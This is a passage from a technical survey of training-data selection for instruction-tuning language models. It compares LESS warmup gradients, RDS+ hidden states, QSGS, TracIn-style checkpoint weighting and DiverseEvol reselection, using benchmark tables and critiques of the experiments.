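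Computing Adam-adjusted features requires saving the optimiser's averages along with the weights, since the averages can't be recovered from the weights alone. The averages are also specific to one adapter, so if the final run updates all the weights instead of an adapter, the adjusted features describe a somewhat different optimiser from the one used in that run.

Xia and colleagues repeated the procedure with three different warmup samples on Llama-2-7B. The trained models' scores had standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 points on each benchmark, so the choice of warmup sample had a modest effect on performance. The selected subsets could still have differed a lot, because models trained on different subsets can perform equally well.

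Skipping the warmup avoids only the shorter part of the computation. Computing the features took longer, 48 hours on one A100 GPU or about 12 hours per checkpoint, so most of the compute time depends on how many checkpoints one uses.

### What the warmup was worth on Llama-2-7B

Xia and colleagues compared features from five sources. They used each source's features to select the 5% of the pool most relevant to a target set, then trained Llama-2-7B on that selection. They used two models as downloaded, the pretrained base model and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already tuned for conversation. The other three sources were warmup runs on different shares of the pool. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), TyDiQA (questions about a passage, in several languages) and BBH. The step counts below all assume four epochs.

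| Source of the features | Warmup steps, approx. | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | – | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| Base model | 0 | 46.7 | 52.1 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| Chat model | 0 | 47.9 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 46.2 |
| Warmup on 5% | 420 | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 49.3 |
| Warmup on 25% | 2,100 | 51.3 | 57.0 | 41.5 | 49.9 |
| Warmup on 100% | 8,500 | 51.6 | 57.9 | 41.9 | 50.5 |

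Features from either downloaded model gave almost no improvement over random choice, while a 5% warmup gained 3.3 points. Each further increase in warmup size added only about 0.6 points. A warmup on the whole pool also removes much of the benefit of selecting data, since it requires training on all of it, and the model trained that way already averages 49.6.

However, the comparison changes several things at once. The downloaded models came without Adam's averages, so Xia and colleagues used plain gradients for them. They also used only one checkpoint from each downloaded model, but four from the warmup run.

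Their own tests give some idea of how much each difference matters. Using plain gradients explains only a small part of the base model's poor result, since it lowered the score by only 0.8 points in the earlier comparison of optimiser adjustments, which followed a warmup on the whole pool. The number of checkpoints matters more, since a single warmup checkpoint averaged 47.8, which is 1.6 points above the base model. If Adam accounts for 0.8 of those points, as it did after the full warmup, only about 0.8 remains for the change in the weights.

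This subtraction is rough, because the effects may not add up and Adam's contribution could differ after a shorter warmup. The difference of 0.8 is also not much larger than the variation between runs. A cleaner test would compare plain gradients from the base model with plain gradients from one warmup checkpoint. The experimenter would need to specify which weights the base model's gradients are taken with respect to, because half of the gradient is zero in a fresh LoRA adapter. The table is good evidence that the LESS procedure as a whole beats using a downloaded model, but weaker evidence that changing the weights is the reason.

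The chat model's result is harder to explain because the model has already learned to answer instructions, so one might expect its features to reflect skill rather than format. Xia and colleagues suggest the cause may be a mismatch between the data a model has seen and the pool. The answers in FLAN V2 average only 31 tokens, and a model tuned to write full conversational replies may assign such answers low probability. Its errors would then still come largely from format, though for a different reason than the base model's.

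These results come from a 2023 model and concern relevance. Newer base models are often trained on far more text, including text that resembles instructions, so a warmup may change them less. LESS never compares candidates with one another, so the table can't show whether the base model would give poor estimates of diversity too.

### How short a warmup can be

In *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026) tested shorter warmups with QSGS, a method that compares candidates with one another. QSGS adds examples one at a time, rewarding relevance to the target set and penalising similarity to the examples already chosen. It then adds up to ten synthetic examples to cover what the pool lacks. It computes both relevance and similarity from gradient features at four warmup checkpoints.

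The test used Llama-2-7B and MMLU, with only 0.5% of the same pool selected, or about 1,350 examples. Performance rose steadily as the warmup grew from 0.5% to 10% of the pool. With a 0.5% warmup, the selected data did worse than random choice. Going from 5% to 10% added 0.6 points but required twice as much warmup training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that noisy gradients make even a diversity-aware method ineffective.

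If the batch size was 128, as in LESS, the 0.5% warmup lasted only about 44 steps. That may be too few for Adam's averages to settle, and while m is still large, all candidates look alike and the similarity penalty has much less effect. A very short warmup could therefore damage an Adam-adjusted similarity matrix, a problem that plain gradients from the same checkpoint would avoid.

The ablation doesn't separate the warmup's effect on relevance from its effect on diversity. In another test, replacing a simple relevance ranking with the combined rule raised MMLU from 45.9 to 47.4, so the diversity penalty contributes. But the best setting gave the penalty only a small weight, so a poor warmup may have hurt results mainly through the relevance scores. The result for random choice was also noisy, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

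The benefit of longer warmups fits poorly with the usual argument that a warmup imitates the final run. Training on 1,350 selected examples for four epochs in batches of 128 would also take about 44 steps, so the 0.5% warmup is the closest in length to the final run, but it gave the worst features. In the LESS experiments too, the best features came from a warmup about twenty times as long as the final run. Longer warmups evidently help for some reason other than matching the model that the selected data will train. Perhaps they remove formatting errors that hide more useful differences between examples, or perhaps they give Adam better moving averages.

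### Hidden states without a warmup

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, skip the warmup and the gradients altogether. Their method, RDS+, runs each example through the pretrained model once and averages the last layer's vectors, giving the token at position i the weight

wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L),

where L is the number of tokens. Later tokens count for more because they draw on more of the text. The method then compares each candidate with the target set by cosine similarity. The target examples take turns, each claiming the closest candidate that is still available, until the subset is full. This spreads the selection over the target examples, but it measures relevance and doesn't stop two near-duplicates from both getting in.

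When each method chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 for each of seven tasks, RDS+ averaged 46.4 with Llama-2-7B, LESS averaged 44.2, and the better of two kinds of random selection averaged 42.2. With the full pool of 5.8 million, RDS+ reached 50.5 and random selection at most 41.1. Ivison and colleagues didn't run LESS on the full pool because it would have needed three gradient passes over all the data. By their rule of thumb, a training step takes three times as much compute per token as reading the text, so those passes would take about nine times as much compute as the single pass for RDS+.

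Most of RDS+'s lead over LESS on the smaller pool comes from Codex, a set of programming problems, where RDS+ scored 31.8 and LESS scored 19.6, well below random choice. Without Codex, RDS+ averages 48.9 and LESS 48.4. LESS was ahead by more than five points on TyDiQA, one of the benchmarks in its original tests. All the scores except those for random choice come from single runs, so the evidence that RDS+ is about as good as LESS and uses much less compute is stronger than the evidence that it is better.

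Not every hidden-state feature works this well. When Xia and colleagues used only the last layer's vector at the last token, the selected data averaged 42.8 on their three benchmarks, 3.2 points below random selection. That test also used a different pool and a different rule for picking examples than the RDS+ experiments, so the choice of token may not fully explain the worse result.

A similarity matrix built from the pretrained model's hidden states needs no random warmup sample or optimiser state, so anyone with the same model and text can reproduce it. The hidden states can make all examples look similar, though, unless one first subtracts the average vector, as CKA does. RDS+ has so far proved useful for measuring relevance, but this doesn't establish that distances between candidates are equally informative.

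### Warmed-up gradients against untouched hidden states

LESS and RDS+ differ in the features they use and in how they pick examples, and earlier studies often changed both at once. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) varied one while holding the other fixed. They took gradient features from four checkpoints of a 316-step warmup on 10,000 random examples, and RDS+ hidden-state features from the base model. They also tested GTR, a text-embedding model unrelated to the model being trained.

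In one experiment, they ordered about 198,000 candidates by closeness to the target set, divided them into ten bands, and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each band. If closeness is informative, the nearest band should produce the lowest loss on the target examples and the farthest band the highest. With gradient features, the losses largely followed this pattern on all five tasks. With the hidden states and the text embeddings, the relation was weak or inconsistent, and in some cases the farthest band gave the lowest loss.

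Gradient features have an advantage here because their inner products estimate changes in loss. Lower loss also didn't always lead to better answers. In the nearest bands alone, the text embeddings beat the gradients on four of the five tasks despite a much higher loss.

Nayak and colleagues compared the features at budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples, using the same turn-taking rule. On Llama-2-7B, gradients gave the best results on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), while RDS+ was best on GSM8K. On Codex, random choice was competitive at the larger budgets.

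The ranking changed with the pool. When the candidates came from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection with more mathematics and code, RDS+ and the text embeddings often matched or beat the gradients on BBH, Codex and GSM8K, but the gradients kept their lead on TyDiQA. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B, a newer model, did better with no fine-tuning than after training on the selected data, and in such a case choosing a different checkpoint will not fix the selection.

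None of this isolates the effect of the starting checkpoint, because the gradients always came from warmed-up models and the hidden states always came from the base model. A fuller experiment would add gradients from the base model and RDS+ features from the warmup checkpoints. The second addition takes little extra compute for anyone who already runs LESS, since the checkpoints exist and each needs only one more forward pass over the pool. The study also always measures closeness to a target set, so it doesn't show which checkpoint best separates redundant candidates from distinct ones.

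### Warming up a different model

The model used to select data can differ from the model being trained. Xia and colleagues used features from a warmed-up Llama-2-7B to choose data for Llama-2-13B and for Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. Both models did about as well with these subsets as with subsets chosen using their own features.

| Model trained | Random choice | Features from Llama-2-7B | Its own features |
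|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 51.1 | 54.0 | 53.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.1 | 59.4 | 59.4 |

The figures are averages over the same three benchmarks as before. Llama-2-7B gained almost nothing over random choice from using its own features without a warmup. A warmup on the pool may therefore matter more than taking features from the target model itself, although the two results come from different target models and the confounds in the no-warmup test still apply.

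Smaller selection models are less predictable. Xia and colleagues used three small Pythia models, with 14 million to 1 billion weights, to choose TyDiQA training data for Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B scored 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7 with the chosen data, compared with 52.7 with randomly chosen data, in one run each. Nayak and colleagues later found that a Pythia model with 160 million weights often did no better than random choice. But two SmolLM models of about the same size matched or beat random choice on every task, and sometimes beat Llama-2-7B's own features. One had trained on 600 billion tokens and the other on 2 trillion, but neither was consistently better.

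All of these small models also went through the warmup, so using them takes less compute per step but doesn't remove any steps. With hidden states, one can both skip the warmup and use a smaller model. Ivison and colleagues report strong results for RDS+ with smaller models, even those from other families, and no gain from models larger than Llama-2-7B.

The main evidence that diversity can be measured without a warmup is the close correlation between G-Vendi and accuracy described earlier, which needed only a small chat model, used as downloaded. Downloaded models did poorly in LESS, but the task there was to pick the top 5% of examples, which depends on getting individual examples right. A diversity measure is a total over thousands of examples, so it can still be accurate when the individual similarities contain a lot of error.

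### When each starting point makes sense

A warmup run is the safest choice for gradient features, particularly if the selection also uses relevance to a target set. The successful warmups here ran for about 300 to 400 steps on a random sample of the pool, in the same format as the final run. Much shorter runs are risky with Adam-adjusted features. If a few hundred steps take too much compute, using plain gradients or warming up a smaller model is more sensible than cutting the warmup to a few dozen steps.

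The pretrained model is a reasonable source of hidden-state features, and for pools of several million examples it may be the only practical one. On present evidence, its gradients are a poor basis for selection, but they are still worth computing for a sample of the pool as a reference point for measuring early drift.

A chat model makes sense when it is the model to be fine-tuned further, since the run then starts from its weights. It still needs a warmup before its gradients are measured if the new data are unlike the conversations it was tuned on. In the LESS experiments, using a chat model in place of a base model without warmup gave no overall advantage.

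A downloaded chat model can also be used to compare the diversity of whole datasets when there is no target set, as in G-Vendi. Before using it to choose individual examples, it helps to select one subset with its features and another with features from a short warmup. If the two subsets overlap little and each has a much worse Vendi score under the other model, the starting point determines what counts as diverse, and the longer warmup is easier to justify.

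## Combining features from several checkpoints

A warmup run that saves a checkpoint after every epoch gives several sets of features for the same pool, and their similarity matrices can differ. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum over checkpoints, a method from research on tracing a model's predictions back to its training data.

### From one training step to a whole run

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a method called TracIn. For training in which each step uses one example, they define the influence of a training example z on a test example z′ as the total drop in the loss on z′ over all the steps that use z. The influences of all training examples then add up to the total drop in the loss on z′ during training.

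Measuring this directly would mean computing the loss on z′ before and after every step. The first-order approximation introduced earlier avoids that. According to it, one step on z lowers the loss on z′ by about

η ⟨∇ℓ(z′;θ), ∇ℓ(z;θ)⟩.

Adding this product over the steps that use z estimates z's influence over the run. If a step uses a batch of b examples, each example's product is divided by b. Pruthi and colleagues checked the approximation on a small classifier of handwritten digits and found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss.

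The sum still needs the weights at every step, and training runs save only a few checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues therefore assume that training visits each example once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate, and they use the next saved checkpoint in place of the exact weights. With T checkpoints θ₁, …, θ_T, this gives

Inf(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ ⟨∇ℓ(z′;θₜ), ∇ℓ(z;θₜ)⟩.

The formula also works for an example that the run never used. In that case, it estimates what would have happened if the model had been trained on the example at each checkpoint. Data selection relies on this interpretation because a warmup on 5% of the pool never uses the other 95%.

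### The LESS score

Xia and colleagues adapt the sum to instruction tuning by replacing the candidate's gradient with its Adam update Γ and the inner product with a cosine:

Score(z, z′) = Σₜ η̄ₜ cos(∇ℓ(z′;θₜ), Γ(z;θₜ)).

Here η̄ₜ is the mean learning rate during epoch t. LESS uses the mean because the learning rate also falls within an epoch, and using its exact value would favour some examples merely because they came up early. If the target task has several subtasks, LESS averages the target gradients within each one, scores the candidate against each average, and keeps the highest score.

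In TracIn, late checkpoints count for less partly because gradients shrink as the model fits its data. Taking cosines normalises the gradients, which removes this effect and leaves only the learning rates to set each checkpoint's weight. The example settings in Princeton NLP's code for LESS use checkpoints from steps 105, 211, 317 and 420, whose learning rates give them 42%, 32%, 19% and 6% of the total weight. With a constant learning rate, all four would have equal weight.

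### Why similarity among candidates needs its own argument

The LESS score measures relevance to a target. If z′ is another candidate rather than a target example, the TracIn sum estimates how much training on one candidate lowers the loss on the other. The derivation gives no reason to penalise this apparent redundancy, because in a first-order approximation the benefits of two candidates to the target add up, however similar the candidates are. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the formula would predict twice the improvement from two copies of an example.

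Redundancy appears only when one accounts for how training on one example changes the value of another. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, derive this effect for a whole training run. In the simplest case, plain gradient descent trains on A and then on B, with the same learning rate η. Let g_A and g_B be their gradients at those steps, and let g_v be the gradient of a target example at the end. If one approximates B's Hessian by g_B g_Bᵀ, then including A lowers the final loss on the target by about

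η⟨g_v, g_A⟩ − η²⟨g_A, g_B⟩⟨g_B, g_v⟩.

The first term is the benefit that TracIn would estimate, except that g_v comes from a later checkpoint. The second term is the part of that benefit that B would have supplied anyway. It grows with the similarity between A and B and is zero if B is irrelevant to the target. Wang and colleagues give the example of a text about quantum computing, which has less influence on the final model if many similar texts follow it.

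This supports penalising similarity among candidates, but the correction differs from a checkpoint sum. The correction compares A's gradient at one step with B's gradient at a later step, whereas the sum takes both gradients from the same checkpoint. The correction also depends on the gradient lengths and on the product of two learning rates. Weighting each checkpoint by the square of its learning rate would therefore be closer to the derivation. With the LESS learning rates, the four checkpoints would get 55%, 32%, 11% and 1% of the total weight.

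Adam adds another complication. LESS uses plain gradients for the target and Adam updates for the candidates, so applying its formula to two candidates can give a different result depending on their order. A similarity matrix must be symmetric, and QSGS achieves this by using the Adam update for both. But if we ignore the running average m, an Adam step on A lowers the loss on B by η⟨g_B, g_A/√v⟩, so using the Adam update for both divides by √v once too often. Dividing each gradient by the fourth root of v instead would give the correct product and keep the matrix symmetric.

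### One vector for several checkpoints

QSGS measures the similarity of two candidates by the weighted sum of their cosines at the four warmup checkpoints. It doesn't have to build four similarity matrices, because a single longer vector per candidate gives the same result. Let φᵢ(θₜ) be the normalised feature of candidate i at checkpoint t. Scale each feature by the square root of the learning rate and join the results end to end:

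eᵢ = [√η̄₁ φᵢ(θ₁), …, √η̄_T φᵢ(θ_T)].

The inner product of two such vectors is

eᵢ · eⱼ = Σₜ (√η̄ₜ φᵢ(θₜ)) · (√η̄ₜ φⱼ(θₜ))

= Σₜ η̄ₜ Kᵢⱼ(θₜ).

Every joined vector eᵢ has the same squared length, Σₜ η̄ₜ. Dividing the dot products of these vectors by Σₜ η̄ₜ gives a weighted average of the checkpoints' similarity matrices, with ones on the diagonal. The Vendi score, farthest-point selection and k-means can use the joined vectors like any other features. Pruthi and colleagues had already proposed joining gradients from several checkpoints so that standard nearest-neighbour software could find influential examples quickly.

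Joining four features of 8,192 numbers makes a vector of 32,768, which Zhao and colleagues shrink with a second random projection. If Πₜ is the block of the random matrix that multiplies checkpoint t's part, the result is

Σₜ √η̄ₜ Πₜ φᵢ(θₜ).

Each checkpoint gets its own independent random projection, and the projected features are added together. If each checkpoint's weight in the sum is known in advance, one could keep a running total of fixed size and discard each checkpoint's features after adding them.

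In Zhao and colleagues' test on Llama-2-7B and MMLU, the second projection worked best at 1,024 dimensions. Full-dimensional gradients scored 45.1, lower than projected gradients of any size tested. Zhao and colleagues suggest that cosines in very high dimensions are close to zero, so the similarity penalty disappears, and that projection restores it. This explanation is doubtful, because a random projection adds noise to the cosines but doesn't systematically make similar examples look more similar.

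The method as a whole did well on small budgets. The table shows averages over MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH after training on 0.5% of the pool.

| Model | Random choice | LESS | QSGS | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.0 | 44.6 | 46.8 | 49.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.1 | 55.5 | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 68.9 |

QSGS beat LESS in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. On MMLU with Llama-2-7B, its lead grew from 0.9 points with 5% of the pool selected to 2.7 points with 0.5%, as expected if redundancy matters more in a small subset. Replacing its selection rule with k-center lowered the MMLU score by 1.6 points, so the way the method used the features also mattered.

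None of this shows that combining checkpoints improves a diversity measure. LESS and QSGS both combine four checkpoints with the same kind of weights, and Zhao and colleagues didn't vary the number of checkpoints or their weights.

### Four ways to combine, four different choices

Joining the vectors averages the similarity matrices. Other options are to average the gradient vectors, average each possible subset's diversity scores across checkpoints, or select a subset at each checkpoint and take the union. These methods can all give different answers.

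Suppose three candidates have gradients in a plane, so an angle gives each gradient's direction. At the early checkpoint, A is at 0°, B at 40° and C at 90°. At the later checkpoint, A is still at 0°, B is at 70° and C is at 5°. The two checkpoints count equally, and the budget allows two examples.

| Pair | Cosine, early | Cosine, later | Cosine of averaged gradients | Average cosine | Average Vendi score |
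|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.77 | 0.34 | **0.57** | 0.55 | 1.66 |
| A and C | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | **0.50** | 1.51 |
| B and C | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 | **1.71** |

The most diverse pair under each method is in bold. Averaging the gradients selects A and B, averaging the similarity matrices selects A and C, and averaging the Vendi scores selects B and C. The early checkpoint alone would select A and C, and the later one alone would select A and B. The union of these two pairs contains all three candidates, which exceeds the budget.

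Averaging gradients gives the strangest result. B and C are never less than 50° apart, yet their averages, at 55° and 47.5°, are almost the same. The reason is that the inner product of two summed vectors contains cross terms:

(φᵢ(s) + φᵢ(t)) · (φⱼ(s) + φⱼ(t)) = Kᵢⱼ(s) + Kᵢⱼ(t) + φᵢ(s)·φⱼ(t) + φᵢ(t)·φⱼ(s).

The last two terms compare one candidate at the early checkpoint with the other at the later one. Joining the vectors keeps the checkpoints separate, so these terms never arise. Using an independent random projection for each checkpoint makes them close to zero, so QSGS can safely add its projected features.

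Averaging the similarity matrices can make a subset look diverse even though it is redundant for part of the run. For example, A and C are nearly identical at the later checkpoint, but their average cosine of 0.50 gives a Vendi score of 1.76. Because entropy is concave, the Vendi score of an averaged matrix is at least as high as the geometric mean of the separate scores.

Averaging the Vendi scores penalises such a subset more heavily. Comparing each subset's lowest score is stricter still, and those scores are 1.43 for A and B, 1.01 for A and C, and 1.60 for B and C. But a pool has far too many subsets to score, so a practical method would use the averaged matrix to find a few good ones and then score each at every checkpoint.

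A union wastes part of the budget when the pool contains near-duplicates. If two candidates are almost identical at both checkpoints, one checkpoint may select the first and the other the second. Both are then in the union, because nothing compares the two subsets.

### What extra checkpoints added in LESS

Xia and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and 5% of the pool to test whether LESS needs all four checkpoints. For comparison, the table repeats the earlier figures for random choice and the base model.

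| Source of the features | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| Base model | 46.7 | 52.1 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| One warmup checkpoint | 48.2 | 54.9 | 40.2 | 47.8 |
| Four warmup checkpoints | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 49.3 |

The default method leads the base model by 3.1 points. One warmup checkpoint provides 1.6 of those points and the other three add 1.5, so about half of the apparent benefit of a warmup comes from using several checkpoints. The switch to Adam updates can't explain the gain from the extra checkpoints, because both warmup rows use Adam updates. That gain appears on all three benchmarks and is larger than the variation between runs.

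Xia and colleagues don't specify which epoch the single checkpoint came from. If it was the first, at step 105, the model had completed only a quarter of the warmup, and a later checkpoint might have done better on its own. If it was the last, the other three may have helped because earlier features are more useful. Testing each checkpoint separately would show whether combining them beats the best one.

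The additional checkpoints may also help by reducing noise. Four checkpoints supply four times as many numbers per candidate, and LESS seems to benefit from longer features. In another test, after a warmup on the whole pool, increasing the projection from 1,024 to 8,192 dimensions raised the average from 48.4 to 49.7, with one run at each size. A useful control would apply four independent projections to the gradients from one checkpoint. This would require only one pass to compute gradients, and if it performed as well as using four checkpoints, the stage of training would matter less than the amount of noise.

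All these results concern relevance. Using several checkpoints might help a similarity matrix more than it helps relevance scores, because the matrix depends on individual pairs whose cosines can change a lot. It might help less if the pairs that matter are near-duplicates at every checkpoint.

### Which checkpoints to use, and how to weight them

Many people who trace the influence of training data use only the last checkpoint, because using several adds a lot of computation, according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024). Pruthi and colleagues warn that using only the final model can give noisy results. On handwritten digits, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the full sum over every training step better than scores from the last checkpoint did.

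They recommend taking checkpoints from periods when the loss falls steadily, with more of them where it falls faster. They advise against using checkpoints from the very beginning, when the loss fluctuates, or from after convergence, when gradients are tiny. In the digits experiment, checkpoints with large drops in loss matched the full sum better than the same number of evenly spaced ones.

Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, use a similar rule in FG-Trac, a system that keeps an auditable record of how each training example was used. FG-Trac keeps three checkpoints at which the validation loss has dropped substantially, and adds their gradient products without weighting them. They tested it on an image classifier and a network for brain scans, using gradients from the last layer only. They didn't compare their three checkpoints with any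 other choice, so their tests show that the rule is practical but not that it gives better scores.

Part of the reasoning behind this rule does not apply to normalised features. Late gradients add little to a TracIn sum because they are short, but after normalisation they count fully unless the learning rate reduces their weight. Zhao and colleagues' proposal to give early checkpoints more weight has the same problem. They argue that gradients before convergence are much larger and more informative, but their formula divides every gradient by its length. Early checkpoints get more weight in QSGS only because the learning rate was higher then.

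There is little evidence for unequal weights. When Pruthi and colleagues searched for mislabelled images, weighting checkpoints equally worked about as well as weighting them by learning rate. They found more mislabelled deer and frogs with the checkpoint from epoch 30, and more mislabelled trucks with the one from epoch 150. But they ranked images by the product of each gradient with itself, which is its squared length. This product is always one after normalisation, so the result doesn't show that similarities between images differed across epochs. The closest test of diversity is the earlier TAGCOS comparison, where checkpoints from before convergence did better, but mostly because of one benchmark.

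A more direct approach is to choose checkpoints by how much the similarities between examples change from one checkpoint to the next. One would save many checkpoints and compare their similarity matrices on a sample of candidates. If two neighbouring checkpoints give nearly the same matrix, the second adds little. A fall in the loss is a weaker guide, because it can happen on every example while the similarities stay the same.

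### The cost of each checkpoint

Gradient computation and storage both grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. For the 270,000 candidates in LESS, each of the four checkpoints took 12 GPU hours and 4.4 gigabytes of storage. At the same rate, one checkpoint for the 5.8 million examples of Tulu V2 would take about 260 GPU hours and 95 gigabytes. Keeping a running total of projected features holds storage constant as checkpoints are added, but it doesn't reduce gradient computation. Recomputing features for only some of the candidates can reduce it.

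Zhao and colleagues report 304 GPU hours for the warmup and 48 for the gradient features, on a different type of GPU. By these figures, extra checkpoints seem to need little compute compared with the warmup. But the figures are hard to explain, because the warmup processes about 54,000 examples over its four epochs, while the feature computation processes more than a million.

Leaving out the last LESS checkpoint would reduce gradient computation by a quarter. That checkpoint has only 6% of the learning-rate weight, so dropping it and rescaling the other weights changes any averaged cosine by at most 0.13. The change would usually be much smaller, because the learning rate is close to zero by then and the model barely changes during the last epoch.

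### What a sum hides about timing

A weighted sum gives each candidate one relevance score for the whole run. If two checkpoints count equally, a candidate with cosines of 0.8 and 0 gets the same score as one with 0.4 at both, even though the first is useful only early in training and the second is moderately useful throughout. Averaging the similarity between candidates has the same problem, because a pair that is redundant for half the run can get the same score as a pair that is somewhat similar throughout.

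Wang and colleagues argue that timing is too important to ignore. They define an example's influence at a particular step as the change in the final model's loss if that step had left the example out and the rest of training had continued as before. TracIn measures an example's effect immediately after the step, whereas this definition also includes what later training does to that effect. To first order, the influence of an example z used at step s is

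ηₛ ∇ℓ(v;θ_end)ᵀ [∏ₖ (I − ηₖHₖ)] ∇ℓ(z;θₛ),

where v is a validation example and the product runs over all later steps k, each with its own Hessian Hₖ. Later training can shrink an early effect until little of it remains.

They measured this influence while training Pythia-410M, a small language model, on 1% of the Pile, a large collection of text. The influence was high very briefly at the start, then low for a long period, and rose gradually towards the end. They also tried choosing training batches by how similar their gradients were to those of a validation set. Choosing this way for only the first 4% of training, and at random afterwards, gave about half the benefit of doing so throughout. Choosing this way only during the early and late periods of high influence, which together made up less than half of the run, gave about the full benefit.

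The late rise is a reason to question weighting checkpoints by learning rate, which gives the last epoch very little weight. Examples near the end are followed by less training that could overwrite their effect. But the rise occurred in pretraining, where the model saw each example once, and the batches were chosen for relevance. In a typical instruction-tuning run, the model sees every selected example once per epoch, so each example affects the model at several stages of training.

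Pruthi and colleagues regard ignoring the order of training examples as an advantage of the checkpoint sum, because another run would visit the examples in a different order. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a 2022 survey, points out that the checkpoint version gives identical training examples the same score, whereas the step-by-step version almost certainly doesn't. It concludes that the checkpoint version is closer to the average influence over random orders.

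If the subset stays fixed and training shuffles it at random, the relevant quantity is the average similarity between examples across checkpoints, so combining checkpoints is reasonable. There is less reason to average if the training data can change during the run, because the selection at each stage could use the similarities measured at that stage. Two examples that are redundant only early in training could then both be useful later.

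## Selecting again in rounds with the current model's hidden states or scores

Reselection means choosing the training subset again during training, using features from the current model. Each selection requires new features for the pool, and hidden states and losses take less compute to refresh than gradients.

### DiverseEvol, step by step

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evolved Diverse Data Sampling for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, apply reselection to the similarities among candidates. Their method, DiverseEvol, starts from the pretrained model LLaMA-7B and repeats a short cycle:

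1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on 100 random examples from the pool.
2. Run the whole pool through the resulting model and average its output hidden states over all tokens, which gives one vector per example.
3. Add the 100 examples that lie farthest from those already chosen, a form of farthest-point selection.
4. Return to the original pretrained weights, fine-tune on the enlarged set, and go back to step 2.

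After ten rounds the training set holds 1,100 examples. Each fine-tuning run lasts three epochs, with batches of 128.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on Dolly's 15,011 human-written examples and on two sets of 52,002 examples with responses from OpenAI models. GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers to three sets of test questions, and each model's score is its total as a percentage of ChatGPT's. Two of the comparison methods also use the current model in every round. Least-confidence sampling picks the examples where the model's confidence in its tokens is lowest, and margin sampling picks those where its two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities. The table shows averages over the three sets of questions.

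| Pool | Whole pool | Random choice | Least confidence | Margin | DiverseEvol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 63.5 | 60.7 | 40.9 | 58.5 | 68.3 |
| Responses from text-davinci-003 | 68.0 | 65.5 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 69.7 |
| Responses from GPT-4 | 81.9 | 79.8 | 64.3 | 70.2 | 81.4 |

DiverseEvol beat random choice in all nine combinations of pool and question set. Its lead over training on the whole pool is less certain, because each selection method's figure is the best of its results over many training-set sizes, while the whole pool has only one result. Least-confidence and margin sampling did worse than random choice on average for every pool, so using the current model in each round evidently does not help by itself.

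The method reduces the number of training examples but not the compute. By the earlier rule of thumb for forward passes, embedding the pool ten times takes as much compute as 3.3 epochs of training on it, and training on the whole pool took three epochs.

### Why rounds can help without new embeddings

Wu and colleagues tested whether selecting in rounds helps by comparing DiverseEvol on Dolly with a version that starts from 100 random examples and picks all the rest at once.

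| Test questions | 700 examples, at once | 700, in rounds | 1,100 examples, at once | 1,100, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-Bench | 73.90 | 79.69 | 73.21 | 77.90 |
| Koala-Bench | 58.10 | 58.78 | 57.56 | 62.29 |
| WizardLM-Bench | 61.82 | 62.94 | 60.97 | 62.15 |

Selecting in rounds scores higher than selecting once in every comparison, by 0.7 to 5.8 points. Wu and colleagues credit this to feedback from the model trained in each round. But they don't specify which model's hidden states the one-time version uses, and they don't test selecting in rounds with fixed embeddings. They also report single scores, with no repeats using different random seeds.

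Ordinary farthest-point selection updates its distances after every pick. With fixed embeddings, it would choose the same examples in ten rounds of 100 as in one round of 1,000, so any difference would have to come from the new embeddings. The algorithm printed in the paper instead measures distances only to examples from earlier rounds, so it never compares two examples picked in the same round.

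Suppose the examples lie on a line, with the first choice at 0 and the candidates at 10, 9.9 and −6, and two more can be chosen. Picking both at once gives 10 and 9.9, which are near-duplicates. Picking one per round gives 10 and then −6, because 9.9 is now close to a chosen example. The second selection is more diverse, even though no embedding has changed. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, smaller rounds alone could explain the gain.

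The method also had little drift to adapt to, because the hidden states of the first and last models used for selection were probably still close to those of the pretrained model. The first 100 examples fit in a single batch, so the first model took about three training steps. The model used for the last selection trained on 1,000 examples and took about 24 steps.

A better control would keep the rounds but take the hidden states from the pretrained model every time. Methods based on embeddings usually do this already because it needs no extra training, according to *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025). *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020) includes two methods that differ in this way, for sentence classification with BERT. Both cluster the candidates with k-means, but one always uses the pretrained model's embeddings and the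 other uses those of the model fine-tuned in the previous round. The study's own method, ALPS, was the most accurate overall, particularly in the early rounds. It uses the pretrained model's language-modelling loss and doesn't need a fine-tuned model.

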